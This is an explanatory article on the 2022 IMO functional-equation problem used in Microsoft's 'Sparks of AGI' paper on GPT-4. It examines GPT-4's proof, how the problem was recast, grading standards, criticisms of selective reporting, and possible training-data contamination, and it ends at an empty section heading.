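# GPT-4 and the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad problem in Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" paper

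## The olympiad problem and Microsoft's test of GPT-4, July 2022 to March 2023

In March 2023 Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and twelve colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same month. GPT-4 is a large language model, meaning that it learns to predict the next word of a text and writes by repeating that prediction. The report argued that GPT-4 showed the beginnings of general intelligence. Its mathematical examples included GPT-4's proof for a problem adapted from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Readers soon disputed how much the example was worth as evidence. The answer depends partly on the problem itself and on how much GPT-4's version differed from the students' version.

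### The problem in Oslo

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Each country sends up to six contestants, who have four and a half hours to work on three problems on each of two days. They can earn up to seven points per problem for a written argument, not just an answer. The organisers' results page, IMO (2022), lists 589 contestants from 104 countries at the July 2022 contest in Oslo, where a gold medal required at least 34 of the 42 points.

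Problem 2, a proposal from the Netherlands, came on the first day. It concerns an unknown function f that takes positive real numbers to positive real numbers. Contestants had to find every such f for which each positive x has exactly one positive y satisfying

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

Bajnok (2025), in *Report on the 63rd Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*, calls that y the partner of x, and the word is worth keeping.

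The only function that works is f(x) = 1/x, which makes the left side x/y + y/x. By the AM-GM inequality, x² + y² ≥ 2xy, with equality only when x = y, because the difference between the two sides is (x − y)². Dividing by xy gives x/y + y/x ≥ 2, again with equality only when x = y, so every number has exactly one partner, itself. The similar function f(x) = 1/(2x) fails because each x has an interval of partners, from about 0.27x to about 3.73x. The function f(x) = 2/x fails because the left side never drops below 4, so no x has a partner.

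The real work is to show that no other function will do, including functions with jumps that nobody would think to try. A short proof on Art of Problem Solving's *2022 IMO Problems/Problem 2* goes in two steps, and runs essentially as follows. The inequality stays the same when x and y change places, so partnership is mutual. Suppose some x has a partner y different from x. Then x is not its own partner, so x·f(x) + x·f(x) > 2, which means f(x) > 1/x. The same goes for y, whose one partner is x, so f(y) > 1/y. But then

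x·f(y) + y·f(x) > x/y + y/x ≥ 2,

and x and y cannot be partners after all. Every number is therefore its own partner, from which f(x) ≤ 1/x follows for all x.

The second step proves that f(x) is at least 1/x. Any y other than x is not the partner of x, so x·f(y) + y·f(x) > 2. Since f(y) ≤ 1/y, it follows that f(x) > 2/y − x/y². As y approaches x, the right side approaches 1/x, so f(x) ≥ 1/x. Together, the two bounds give f(x) = 1/x. Bajnok's proof instead shows first that f must be strictly decreasing. Neither proof assumes that f is continuous. The limit in the second step is of the formula 2/y − x/y², which does not involve f.

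Bajnok reports that 303 of the 589 contestants earned all seven points on Problem 2, while 89 earned one point and 104 earned none. The mean was 4.31, which made it the third-easiest problem on the paper. Problem 3 was much harder, with a mean of 0.81 and only 28 full scores. Problem 2 was middling by the standard of the contest, but the contestants were their countries' national teams, so it is still well beyond most school students. The scores cluster at the two ends, as one would expect of a problem with one decisive idea, because students who saw the idea mostly finished.

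### Microsoft's early look at GPT-4

Microsoft's web page for *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* is dated 22 March 2023. Bubeck and colleagues had worked with a text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Their central claim was that it could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed definition. They started from a 1994 description of intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience, and they chose tasks to cover those abilities. They used coding and mathematics to test reasoning and abstract thought.

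Microsoft was hardly a neutral examiner. The speaker in *GPT 4*, a video on OpenAI's technical report, complained that the media kept bringing up Microsoft's $10 billion investment. In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), the host, Ashley Llorens, spoke of the "extraordinary privilege" of early access, and he discussed the model's place in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's first author. Bubeck then led the machine learning foundations group at Microsoft Research and has since joined OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*. Microsoft's interest matters more for how the paper chose and described its examples than for a proof, which readers can check line by line.

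On the podcast, Bubeck gave two reasons why his team had turned away from standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that researchers usually use to compare models. First, outsiders did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on. The model "might have seen everything", so a good score on a public test could reflect recall. His example was BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from Google. Its creators had hidden a code in the files so that people could tell whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 had learned the code. Second, the existing tests were too easy. He also worried about exams designed for people, such as mock job interviews for programmers, which GPT-4 passed with top marks. Such exams do not check for things that every human candidate has and GPT-4 lacked, such as a memory that lasts from one day to the next.

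Instead, he wanted creative and difficult questions whose answers nobody could find online. He acknowledged that when the team began with mathematical questions and puzzles, they wondered each time whether the solution was somewhere on the internet and the model was only matching patterns. A drawing won him over. He asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing figures from code, and it wrote a program that drew a recognisable one. He was fairly sure that no such program existed online.

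An olympiad problem does not fit that preference well. Students had seen Problem 2 in July 2022, and people discuss and solve such problems in public right away. Changing its form would at least keep the question from matching the published wording. Bubeck did not say in the interview whether the researchers changed it for that reason.

Speaking in general terms, Bubeck told Llorens that GPT-4 could solve "Olympiad-level mathematical problems" and yet make primary-school mistakes when adding two numbers. He thought two weaknesses were serious for mathematics in particular. The model could not plan ahead, and once it had made an error, it went on to justify the mistake because the error had become part of the text it was continuing. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" has a separate section on the lack of planning. The paper presented the olympiad proof as the high end of a very uneven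 performance, so it is unfair to treat the proof as the paper's whole account of GPT-4's mathematics.

### What GPT-4 received

The wording of the prompt survives in a blog post, *mathematics vs ai*, whose author wrote a year later to persuade mathematicians that they should take such examples seriously. The post places the problem in section 4.4 of the paper and quotes it. GPT-4 was to suppose that g is "a continuous smooth function" and that for every x > 0 there is one and only one y > 0 with

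g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy.

Then came the question: "Can you prove that g(x) = x²?"

This looks like a different problem, and a short substitution shows how close the two are. In the olympiad's inequality put x = 1/s and y = 1/t:

(1/s)·f(1/t) + (1/t)·f(1/s) ≤ 2.

Multiply both sides by st, which is positive:

t·f(1/t) + s·f(1/s) ≤ 2st.

Each term on the left now involves only one variable. If g(s) = s·f(1/s), the condition becomes g(s) + g(t) ≤ 2st, which is the recast problem with other letters. If f(x) = 1/x, then f(1/s) = s and g(s) = s². The step can also be reversed, because f(x) = x·g(1/x). Since every positive number is the reciprocal of exactly one positive number, "exactly one y" in one version matches "exactly one t" in the other. For example, x = 2 and y = 3 are not partners under f(x) = 1/x, because 2/3 + 3/2 = 13/6, which is more than 2. Their reciprocals, s = 1/2 and t = 1/3, are not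 partners under g(s) = s² either, because 1/4 + 1/9 = 13/36, which is more than 2st = 12/36.

So on the positive numbers the two versions are mathematically equivalent, and a proof of one can be rewritten as a proof of the other. But the new form makes it easier to see how to start. In the olympiad's inequality, x multiplies f(y) and y multiplies f(x), so a student has to disentangle them or try functions until 1/x works. In the recast inequality, the two values of g stand alone on the left with 2xy on the right, and anyone who knows that x² + y² ≥ 2xy will think of it immediately. That inequality suggests the answer and is also the main tool for the proof.

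The prompt also differs from the original problem in ways that don't follow from the substitution. The most obvious is that it contains the answer. The contestants had to find all the functions, which meant coming up with 1/x, checking that it works and excluding everything else. GPT-4 was given the answer and only had to do the last of these. I'd guess most contestants found 1/x quickly.

Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) charge in *Brain in a Vat* that "Sparks" simplified the problem to a misleading degree, but even they grant that the original problem's answer, 1/x, is not hard to guess. Being told the answer still helps, because a solver who knows that x² is the only solution need not look for others.

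The assumption that g is "continuous smooth" helps the solver more than it may seem to. A smooth function has no jumps or corners, and the olympiad problem didn't assume this about f. The two-step proof above works for g without assuming continuity, but the assumption allows some shortcuts. Suppose x and y are partners and g(x) + g(y) is strictly less than 2xy. If g is continuous, moving y a tiny distance keeps the sum below 2xy, so x has many partners, which the problem forbids. Partners must therefore satisfy the inequality with exact equality. A solver of GPT-4's version can take that step in one sentence, but a contestant in Oslo who did so would have left a gap in the proof, because the argument doesn't cover functions with jumps.

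In both the olympiad problem and the prompt, x and y range over the positive reals. The quoted prompt omits the condition that the function's values be positive, but the proof never uses that condition. The quoted prompt also gives no hint about method, such as mentioning the AM-GM inequality or suggesting a comparison of g(x) with x². It is unclear from the quotation whether other instructions preceded the question.

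GPT-4 answered with a proof in ordinary mathematical prose. According to *mathematics vs ai*, the proof is coherent reasoning that solves the problem, which would challenge most students. Bubeck and colleagues called the answer a "correct proof". That quotation comes from readers who were examining the page at the time, and the first to quote it did so because he thought the verdict was wrong.

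## GPT-4's proof, step by step

A complete proof of the recast problem makes it easier to judge whether GPT-4's answer deserved to be called a "correct proof". Two numbers x and y are now partners when g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy, and partnership is still mutual.

### A complete proof

The first half carries over from the original problem. If some x had a partner y different from x, neither would be its own partner, so g(x) > x² and g(y) > y². Then

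g(x) + g(y) > x² + y² ≥ 2xy,

by the AM-GM inequality, so x and y would not be partners after all. Every x is therefore its own partner, which means g(x) ≤ x².

The second half rules out values below x². Suppose g(x) = x² − d for some positive d. Take y = x + e, with e positive and small enough that e² ≤ d. The first half gives g(y) ≤ y², and x² + y² equals 2xy + (y − x)², so

g(x) + g(y) ≤ x² − d + y² = 2xy + e² − d ≤ 2xy.

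That makes y a second partner of x, which the problem forbids. For example, let x = 3 and suppose g(3) = 8.75, which is 0.25 short of 9. Then e = 0.5 is small enough, and y = 3.5. Since g(3.5) is at most 12.25, the sum g(3) + g(3.5) is at most 21, which is exactly 2·3·3.5, so 3 would have both 3 and 3.5 as partners.

The bound g(y) ≤ y² holds for every y, so it does not matter how g behaves between 3 and 3.5, and g need not be continuous. In the blog post *Two similar functional inequalities*, Glen works through the original problem and reaches the same point with a picture. He fixes x and draws the curve x/y + y/x, whose lowest point is at height 2, where y = x. If f(x) is smaller than 1/x, a second curve runs beneath the first and dips below 2 over a range of y. He adds that a "bare hands" calculation with y = x + ε would also work, without using continuity. That calculation is e² ≤ d in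 the recast problem, but the algebra is messier in the original, where the condition on e becomes e² ≤ δ·x·(x + e)² if f(x) is less than 1/x by δ.

The proof needs both parts of "exactly one". If the problem required only at least one partner for each number, g(x) = x²/2 would also be a solution, because every number would be its own partner. If it required only at most one, g(x) = x² + 1 would also be a solution, because no number would have a partner.

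### The lines that readers quoted

In March 2023, readers discussing the paper on an online forum quoted a few phrases from GPT-4's proof, mostly from the case where g(x) is greater than x². These phrases are too short to give the whole argument, so anyone checking the proof from them has to reconstruct the missing steps.

In this case GPT-4 wrote y* for the partner of x. It then claimed that g(y*) < (y*)², "since otherwise we would have g(x) + g(y*) > 2xy". The last y has to be y* for this to make sense. With that correction the claim is true, but the reason given for it skips a step. Suppose g(y*) were at least (y*)². Since g(x) is greater than x²,

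g(x) + g(y*) > x² + (y*)² ≥ 2xy*,

again by the AM-GM inequality. But y* is the partner of x, so the sum on the left is at most 2xy*. The assumption fails, and g(y*) is less than (y*)².

The rest of this case is a reconstruction. Doubling the new inequality gives g(y*) + g(y*) < 2(y*)², so y* is its own partner. It is also a partner of x. The two numbers differ because g(x) > x² means that x is not its own partner. So y* has two partners, itself and x, which is a contradiction.

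For example, let x = 3, suppose g(3) = 10, and let y* = 4. Since 3 and 4 are partners, g(3) + g(4) ≤ 2·3·4 = 24, so g(4) is at most 14. Then g(4) + g(4) is at most 28, which is below 2·4·4 = 32, so 4 has two partners, 3 and itself.

GPT-4's argument is the first half of the complete proof in a different order. The complete proof uses the rule of one partner to show that both values are too big, then uses AM-GM to get a contradiction. GPT-4 first uses AM-GM to show that the partner's value is small, then gets a contradiction from the rule of one partner. Neither order is better, and neither needs continuity.

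The readers don't quote GPT-4's treatment of the other case, in which g(x) is less than x². The prompt's assumption that g is continuous makes that case easier, but the quotations don't show whether GPT-4 used the assumption properly.

### From "wrong" to "incomplete"

The reader who first quoted the line about y* thought that the proof was wrong and that the line was "complete nonsense". He had tried to check it in the natural way, by supposing that g(y*) ≥ (y*)², but could not see how to continue from g(x) + g(y*) ≥ g(x) + (y*)². The next step is to use the case's assumption that g(x) > x², and then AM-GM. He thought this was the trickiest part of the proof, so an error there would be serious.

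He also had reason to be suspicious, because people had accepted bad proofs from language models before. His example was a published proof by Minerva, Google's language model for mathematics. The proof relied on the statement that the square of a real number is positive, which is false for zero.

Two replies supplied the missing line, which put x² + y² in the middle of the inequality. One of them called the proof "terribly organized" but "basically right", and pointed out that mathematicians skip algebraic details all the time. The first reader could then follow the argument, and he changed his verdict from "incorrect" to "incomplete". He still considered the proof weak evidence. A proof that left everything as an exercise for the reader would also be correct in some sense, he wrote, but would reveal little about the model's ability.

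"Incomplete" is the better word, at least for the quoted case. The objection was also useful because it came from someone who could do the mathematics. He negated the claim correctly and still got stuck, so the missing step was not obvious to every competent reader, though two others found it.

Some faults remained after the repair. The proof has y where it should have y*. This is a slip, but the line is false as written, because it holds for x's partner y* and not for every y. In the example with x = 3 and y* = 4, if g(4) were 16, the sum would be 26, which is greater than 2·3·y only when y is below about 4.33.

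GPT-4 also wrote that the inequality contradicts "the existence of y* given x", which the first reader found strange. The inequality contradicts the claim that y* is x's partner. It is still consistent with x having a partner, which the problem guarantees.

Another reader noticed the phrase "the uniqueness of y given y" in the second-to-last line of the proof and suspected that GPT-4 was using one letter for two numbers. If that line belongs to the case above, the obvious correction is "the uniqueness of y given y*", meaning that y* can have only one partner. The quotation is too short to confirm this. None of these faults makes the reconstructed argument invalid, but because of them the reader has to work out which number GPT-4 meant.

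### What a strict grader would do

Olympiad graders traditionally give few scores in the middle of the seven-point scale. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, divides papers into those that essentially solve the problem, worth 5 to 7 points, and those that don't, worth 0 to 2. He wrote the guide for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, which he describes as harsher than the IMO, though even its graders usually don't deduct points for typos.

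His sample marking schemes include two omissions that resemble GPT-4's. In a number theory problem, a student who states without proof that 2ʳ − 1 is a square only when r = 1 loses one point if the rest is correct. In a geometry problem, a solution that gives no justification for a step involving spiral similarity (a rotation combined with a change of size) gets 4 points, even if adding the details would complete it. GPT-4's omission looks more like the first, because both missing proofs fit on one line and everyone at an olympiad knows AM-GM.

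At the IMO, a student would also have an advocate, the leader of their national team. Chen, who blogs as vEnhance and graded at both contests, described the procedure in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (2025). Coordinators, as the IMO calls its graders, draw up a marking scheme before they see any scripts. They and the team leaders read the scripts separately, then meet to agree on the scores. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, and the coordinators try to treat every country alike. A leader defending GPT-4's line would presumably have offered the same repair as the forum replies. That wouldn't guarantee full marks, since Chen recalls having to assure leaders in 2025 that one scheme was as strict as it looked.

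Researchers who use language models to grade proofs have to write such standards out in full. The rubric in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves 7 points for a complete and fully rigorous solution and allows 6 for one with "small gaps in logic". A solution with "unjustified claims" cannot get 6, and the next score the rubric describes is 1, for substantial partial progress. The sentence about y* could count as either a small gap or an unjustified claim, so the proof could get 6 points or 1.

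*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate grader to look for logical gaps. The grader must require an explanation for non-trivial inequality steps unless they are well known, and must accept standard techniques without proof. AM-GM is surely well known, so GPT-4's line would have a good chance of passing.

GPT-4's proof would do worse under the grading prompt in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which forbids credit for steps that the author "plausibly intended but did not write down". Unusual notation loses no points if it is unambiguous, but GPT-4's y is ambiguous. The loss is limited, though, because routine work such as standard lemmas and computations can account for at most 3 of the 7 points.

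A strict human grader would most likely treat the quoted case as essentially solved and deduct one point. The mark for the whole proof would also depend on the unquoted case. Since the recast problem lets the solver assume that g is continuous, that mark would be little evidence of how GPT-4 would have scored at the Olympiad in Oslo.

### Brevity or a gap in reasoning

A grader only has to score the written proof. Readers on the forum also wanted to know whether GPT-4 could have supplied the missing step.

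Art of Problem Solving's solution and Glen's both name AM-GM at the step where they need it. Experienced solvers do write short proofs, and Art of Problem Solving notes that its solution is longer than a contest requires and that the idea would take only a few lines. But the words "by AM-GM" would have been enough to prevent most of the argument on the forum. Glen's post shows that even an experienced solver can miss the step, since he first reached the contradiction by a longer route and added the AM-GM shortcut after looking at other people's solutions.

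Even after accepting the repair, the first reader suspected that GPT-4 had jumped to its conclusion. Someone trying to prove g(y*) < (y*)² by contradiction knows that the argument should end with g(x) + g(y*) > 2xy*. A writer could put that down without knowing how to reach it, and the result would look just like GPT-4's sentence. He thought the stray y made this explanation more likely. With a human author, he would have wondered whether the missing reasoning was in the author's head. He thought it too generous to allow for that possibility with a language model, which in his view does no reasoning apart from what appears in its output.

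That last claim is too strong. A model does a lot of computation to produce each word, and it could use a fact as simple as x² + y² ≥ 2xy in that computation without writing it down. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) criticizes GPT-4's ability to plan but makes an exception for what the model can compute internally. The missing line is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was missing, and no evidence that it took place.

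The same evaluation contains an example that weighs against judging GPT-4 generously. GPT-4 was working on a number theory problem about an irrational number, and sensibly began with the number's continued fraction, which produces a sequence of fractions that approach it. If qₙ is the denominator of the nth fraction, GPT-4 needed qₙqₙ₊₁ > √5·qₙ², which it asserted without trying to prove. This means that each denominator must be more than √5, or about 2.24, times the one before. The inequality fails for the golden ratio, whose denominators are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, because no Fibonacci number in this sequence is more than twice the previous one.

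In both assertions, GPT-4 states an inequality it needs without proving it. One inequality has a one-line proof, and the other has a counterexample. The olympiad proof does well on this check, unlike GPT-4's answer to the original problem, which Ma and colleagues judged completely wrong. It matters that GPT-4 chose a true intermediate claim that leads directly to the contradiction, but a single proof can't show how reliably it would do so.

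The first reader proposed a better test, in which the model must prove a statement or give a counterexample, and each problem has two versions, one true and one made false by a small change to an assumption. This problem would suit the test well, because changing "exactly one" to "at least one" makes the claim false, with x²/2 as a counterexample. A model that understood why the proof worked should notice that y* can now have two partners, while one that had only learned what such a proof looks like might write the same contradiction again.

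## Simplification, selection and memorisation: the objections of 2023

A sound proof can still be poor evidence of a model's ability. Critics in 2023 objected that Microsoft had simplified the olympiad problem and chosen which examples to show. They also pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 had been trained on.

### GPT-4 on the original problem

Ma and colleagues thought the simplification could make Microsoft's claim "extremely misleading", and gave GPT-4 Problem 2 in its original wording. They printed GPT-4's answer in full, so readers can see where it goes wrong.

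GPT-4 began by claiming that partners must satisfy the inequality with exact equality, since otherwise a slightly larger y would be a second partner. This shortcut requires f to be continuous, which isn't given in the original problem, and it can fail when f has a jump. Let f(t) = 3/t for every t except 1, and let f(1) = 1/2. The number 1 is its own partner, with a left side of 1. It has no other partner, because for any other y the left side is 3/y + y/2, which is never below about 2.45. This f doesn't solve the problem, since no number except 1 has a partner, but it is still a counterexample to GPT-4's argument, which considers one x at a time and so should hold for x = 1.

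Next, GPT-4 gave the partner of x a name. It used the letter g, but p(x) avoids confusion with the function in Microsoft's version. The claim so far is

x·f(p(x)) + p(x)·f(x) = 2.

GPT-4 then swapped x and p(x) and got

p(x)·f(x) + x·f(p(x)) = 2,

which is the same equation with its terms in the other order. From this repetition it concluded that x·f(p(x)) = p(x)·f(x). But two numbers that add up to 2 could be 0.5 and 1.5, and writing the sum backwards doesn't make them equal. GPT-4 went on to conclude that p(x) = x, which wouldn't follow even if the two terms were equal. If f(t) = t, for instance, then x·f(y) = y·f(x) for every x and y.

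The central step in the problem is to show that no number has a partner other than itself, so p(x) = x. GPT-4 needed the AM-GM inequality to prove this, but the inequality does not appear in its answer. Once p(x) = x, the equation becomes 2x·f(x) = 2, and f(x) = 1/x.

The final check was also wrong. Substituting f(x) = 1/x into the left side should give x/y + y/x, but GPT-4 wrote x·(1/x) + y·(1/x) and said that this equals 2 when x = y. Its expression simplifies to 1 + y/x, which is at most 2 for every y up to x. If it were correct, infinitely many values of y would satisfy the inequality for each x, and 1/x would not be a solution. The answer 1/x was presumably a guess, since nothing in GPT-4's argument establishes it.

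The critics mistakenly describe p(p(x)) = x as the boldest claim in the answer and say it rests on comparing how two equations look. GPT-4 never wrote the claim down, although the swap relies on it, and it is true. Partnership is mutual, so x is a partner of p(x), and p(x) has only one partner. The swap is therefore valid but yields nothing new. The critics were right that the next step fails, and their verdict on the proof is correct.

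The answer only partly supports the charge of simplification. GPT-4 came up with 1/x unaided, so it did not need to be told the answer, as it was in Microsoft's version. That version would have allowed it to assume continuity, which was an error here. The way Microsoft posed the question probably also helped GPT-4 avoid the central error. A solver who has to prove that g(x) = x² can suppose that g(x) is larger or smaller and look for a contradiction, as GPT-4 did in the published proof. When asked to find every f, GPT-4 instead tried to solve equations for f, but did not have enough of them.

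However, Ma and colleagues show a single answer, from a GPT-4 that may have differed from Microsoft's early version. If GPT-4 could solve either version of the problem half the time, one attempt at each would still produce a success on Microsoft's version and a failure on the original a quarter of the time. A better comparison would give both wordings to the same model many times. It would also test the changes separately, for example by keeping the original inequality but adding the answer, or by removing only the word "continuous".

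### What one success can show

Microsoft's example has the same weakness. It is unclear how many times the researchers put the problem to GPT-4, how many other olympiad problems they tried, or whether they tried other wordings first. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good proof on one attempt and nonsense on the next.

If a model succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If researchers try once and publish whatever comes out, a model that succeeds nine times in ten is nine times as likely to give them a correct proof as a model that succeeds one time in ten. If they publish the best of 20 attempts, the better model is almost certain to give them a correct proof, but the worse one also has an 88% chance of doing so, and the published proof is then very little evidence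 of which model they had.

A proof is harder to produce by luck than a short answer such as 1/x or a correct multiple-choice answer. Even if Microsoft's researchers picked the best of many attempts, GPT-4 produced the argument at least once, which supports the claim that it could sometimes write a proof of this kind. But this gives little reason to expect that it would prove a different olympiad problem when a user asked.

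Other results from the time suggest that GPT-4's success rate on hard mathematics was low. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the text-only model's scores on the AMC 10 and AMC 12, two American multiple-choice contests for school students that are much easier than the IMO. It scored 36 and 48 points out of 150, which OpenAI estimated to be between the 10th and 19th percentiles of test takers and between the 19th and 40th, respectively. Ma and colleagues cite a test on 1,192 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions with definite answers. GPT-4 solved 29% of them with a plain prompt and 45% in a more elaborate conversational set-up. At a rate of 29%, a researcher who tried ten such problems would have about a 97% chance of finding at least one that GPT-4 could solve. Proofs are a different task, but a model that fails on most hard problems can still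 easily supply impressive examples.

Researchers can also keep rewording a prompt until it works. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2023), in *Large Language Models' Understanding of Math*, complain that GPT-4 may need more than 100 rounds of prompting before it proves some theorems, and that researchers may then report the success as scientific progress. There is no evidence that Microsoft's researchers did this with the olympiad problem, but readers couldn't tell from a single finished proof.

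Several critics objected to the paper's method in general. One reviewer, under whose review forum readers had criticised the proof, thought that the method mostly consisted of looking at tasks GPT-4 had done well on. The reviewer felt that the paper argued for a conclusion rather than exploring, but found this acceptable as long as it also noted GPT-4's limits. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who is sceptical of current AI, called the paper a press release "masquerading as science" and thought that its claim about early AGI would never survive serious peer review. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University saw it as a prime example of big companies using research papers for publicity without meeting the usual standards of scientific evaluation, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities* (2023), which draws on the *New York Times*. In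 Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, granted that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena" but called its claims over the top.

Marcus mainly argued that the phrase "early version of an AGI system" was so open to interpretation that one might apply it to a calculator. This argument doesn't depend on how Microsoft chose its examples, so even a complete record of attempts on olympiad problems wouldn't settle it. Sap's complaint is more relevant to the proof, because ordinary evaluation includes reporting the number of attempts.

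Bubeck and colleagues had partly answered this in the paper, where they wrote that they had emphasised limitations wherever they found them. They also gave success rates for some arithmetic. When they asked GPT-4 to write out its intermediate steps for expressions such as 116·114 + 178·157, it got all of them right with numbers up to 40, and 90% with numbers up to 200. So it would be unfair to accuse them of hiding GPT-4's failures. But readers cannot infer from arithmetic results how often it failed at olympiad proofs. Stating the number of attempts would have answered the objection better than the paper's section on the lack of planning did.

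### Access to the model

Outsiders could not rerun the test themselves, because Microsoft had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. OnMSFT reports that outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims, and that Microsoft acknowledged that the public version did not perform as well. If the public GPT-4 produced a bad proof, an outsider could not tell whether Microsoft had been lucky or had used a better model.

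OpenAI published one result that suggests the difference is small. GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that uses people's ratings of the model's answers. This is only weak evidence about long proofs, and Microsoft's early version may not have been identical to either version OpenAI tested.

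The public model did not stay the same either. In June 2023 Yousefzadeh and Cao asked GPT-4 to prove that (x − y)² is positive when x and y differ. They wanted the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-4 used a rule that applies only when x − y is positive, but in October it gave a correct proof on the first prompt. Yousefzadeh and Cao suspected that it was drawing on new sources of information, perhaps including other users' prompts. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had replaced the model with a newer version, and chance could also account for the change. Two tests of "GPT-4" a few months apart may not be tests of the same model, which is another reason to be cautious about comparing Microsoft's result with the answer that Ma and colleagues printed.

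Even the later test has become difficult to repeat. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives 26 March 2026 as the date it shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in its API, the service through which programmers use its models. OpenAI scheduled the June 2023 version, which had taken over the plain name "gpt-4", for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By November, GPT-4 was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with that schedule. Some customers can arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, but ordinary researchers can't count on it. Anyone can still check the written proof, but it is probably no longer possible to measure how often GPT-4 could produce it.

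### Whether GPT-4 had seen the problem

A model can also write a correct proof because its training data contained one. Researchers call it contamination when the training data include a test problem or its solution. In 2023 critics raised this worry mostly about GPT-4 as a whole. Marcus, in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*, argued that people who didn't know what OpenAI had trained the model on could not explain its successes or predict its failures. The reviewer on the forum raised the worry about another example in Microsoft's paper, a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, arguing that the proof must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, so the model only had to turn it into verse.

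To test the worry, Yousefzadeh and Cao wrote simple statements whose Lean proofs they could not find with Google, such as the fact that no natural number has a square of 27. GPT-4 failed to prove them, and they concluded that it reproduced and polished proofs it had seen without grasping the concepts. But when they made the problem easier by adding that the number is at least 6, GPT-4 showed that its square is at least 36 and derived the necessary contradiction, 36 ≤ 27. It then chose the wrong Lean rule to finish the proof. The failure looks more like trouble with Lean than with the mathematics, and the olympiad proof was in ordinary prose.

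None of these complaints was about Problem 2. Ma and colleagues examined it, but they accused Microsoft of simplifying it and did not claim that GPT-4 had seen the solution. They suspected memorisation elsewhere, because GPT-4 did better in exams that reward cramming, such as history and biology, than in mathematics and physics.

The dates make direct memorisation of Problem 2 unlikely. According to OpenAI's technical report, the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data (the text from which it first learned to predict words) ends in September 2021, ten months before the contest. But a footnote adds that the data for pre-training and later training includes "a small amount of more recent data". The system card, a safety report in the same document, says training ended in August 2022. The blogger quanghuy1258 had posted a full solution in *An IMO 2022 Problem* by 17 August, after finding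 the problem on Facebook without knowing its origin.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends |
| 11 and 12 July 2022 | Contestants sit the IMO in Oslo, with Problem 2 on the first day |
| August 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training |
| 17 August 2022 | quanghuy1258's solution is online |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and Microsoft publishes its paper |

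A solution could have been in GPT-4's training data by August, but only if it went online within a few weeks of the contest and was included in the small amount of recent data. It could also have been added later, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model. The technical report compares answers from an early GPT-4 with answers from the version of 14 March 2023, and the footnote about recent data covers this later training too. It is unclear whether the version Microsoft used was trained on any of that later data.

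A language model may not learn much from a few pages published shortly before its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested where models' knowledge ends by asking them about events from different periods. For gpt-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 after September 2023, although the paper gives OpenAI's declared cutoff as July 2024. If GPT-4 was similar, scattered pages from the summer of 2022 would have been an unreliable source for a proof. But the test measured recall of news, which is different from recall of a short argument that many people posted at once.

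OpenAI's own checks do not settle whether GPT-4 had memorised the problem. OpenAI searched the training data for questions from the exams and benchmarks it used to test the model, and found some of the exam questions as well as parts of BIG-bench that it had included by accident. The IMO was not among the exams. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of training text, describes OpenAI's method as a search for exact matches after removing spaces. Such a search could have found the published wording of Problem 2 but would have missed the problem in Microsoft's form, where even the inequality is written differently.

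For the same reason, GPT-4 could not have just continued a familiar text when it received Microsoft's version, but it could still have remembered an idea. quanghuy1258's solution includes the same argument as the part of GPT-4's proof that readers quoted. This resemblance is not suspicious given the dates and how few short proofs there are, since people who solve the problem independently will often arrive at this argument. GPT-4 had also surely read many uses of AM-GM and many proofs by contradiction before September 2021, as had the contestants in Oslo. Such familiarity is ordinary mathematical training and does not discredit the proof.

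GPT-4's failure on the original problem is a further reason to doubt that it remembered the solution. Published solutions used the original wording, so a model that had memorised one should have done better on that wording than on Microsoft's. Instead, the answer that Ma and colleagues printed contains a faulty argument unlike the published proofs. Their result therefore strengthens the objection about simplification and weakens the one about memorisation, since an easier form should matter less to a model that is reciting. It is weak evidence, because it is one answer from a possibly different model, and a model can remember that the answer is 1/x without remembering the proof. Only OpenAI could have ruled out contamination, by searching its training data for Problem 2 in both forms and for solutions to it.

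## What later tests showed, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders could have the public versions of GPT-4 write many more proofs, then count the failures, though they could not search OpenAI's training data or rerun the early version Microsoft used.

### GPT-4 on larger sets of problems

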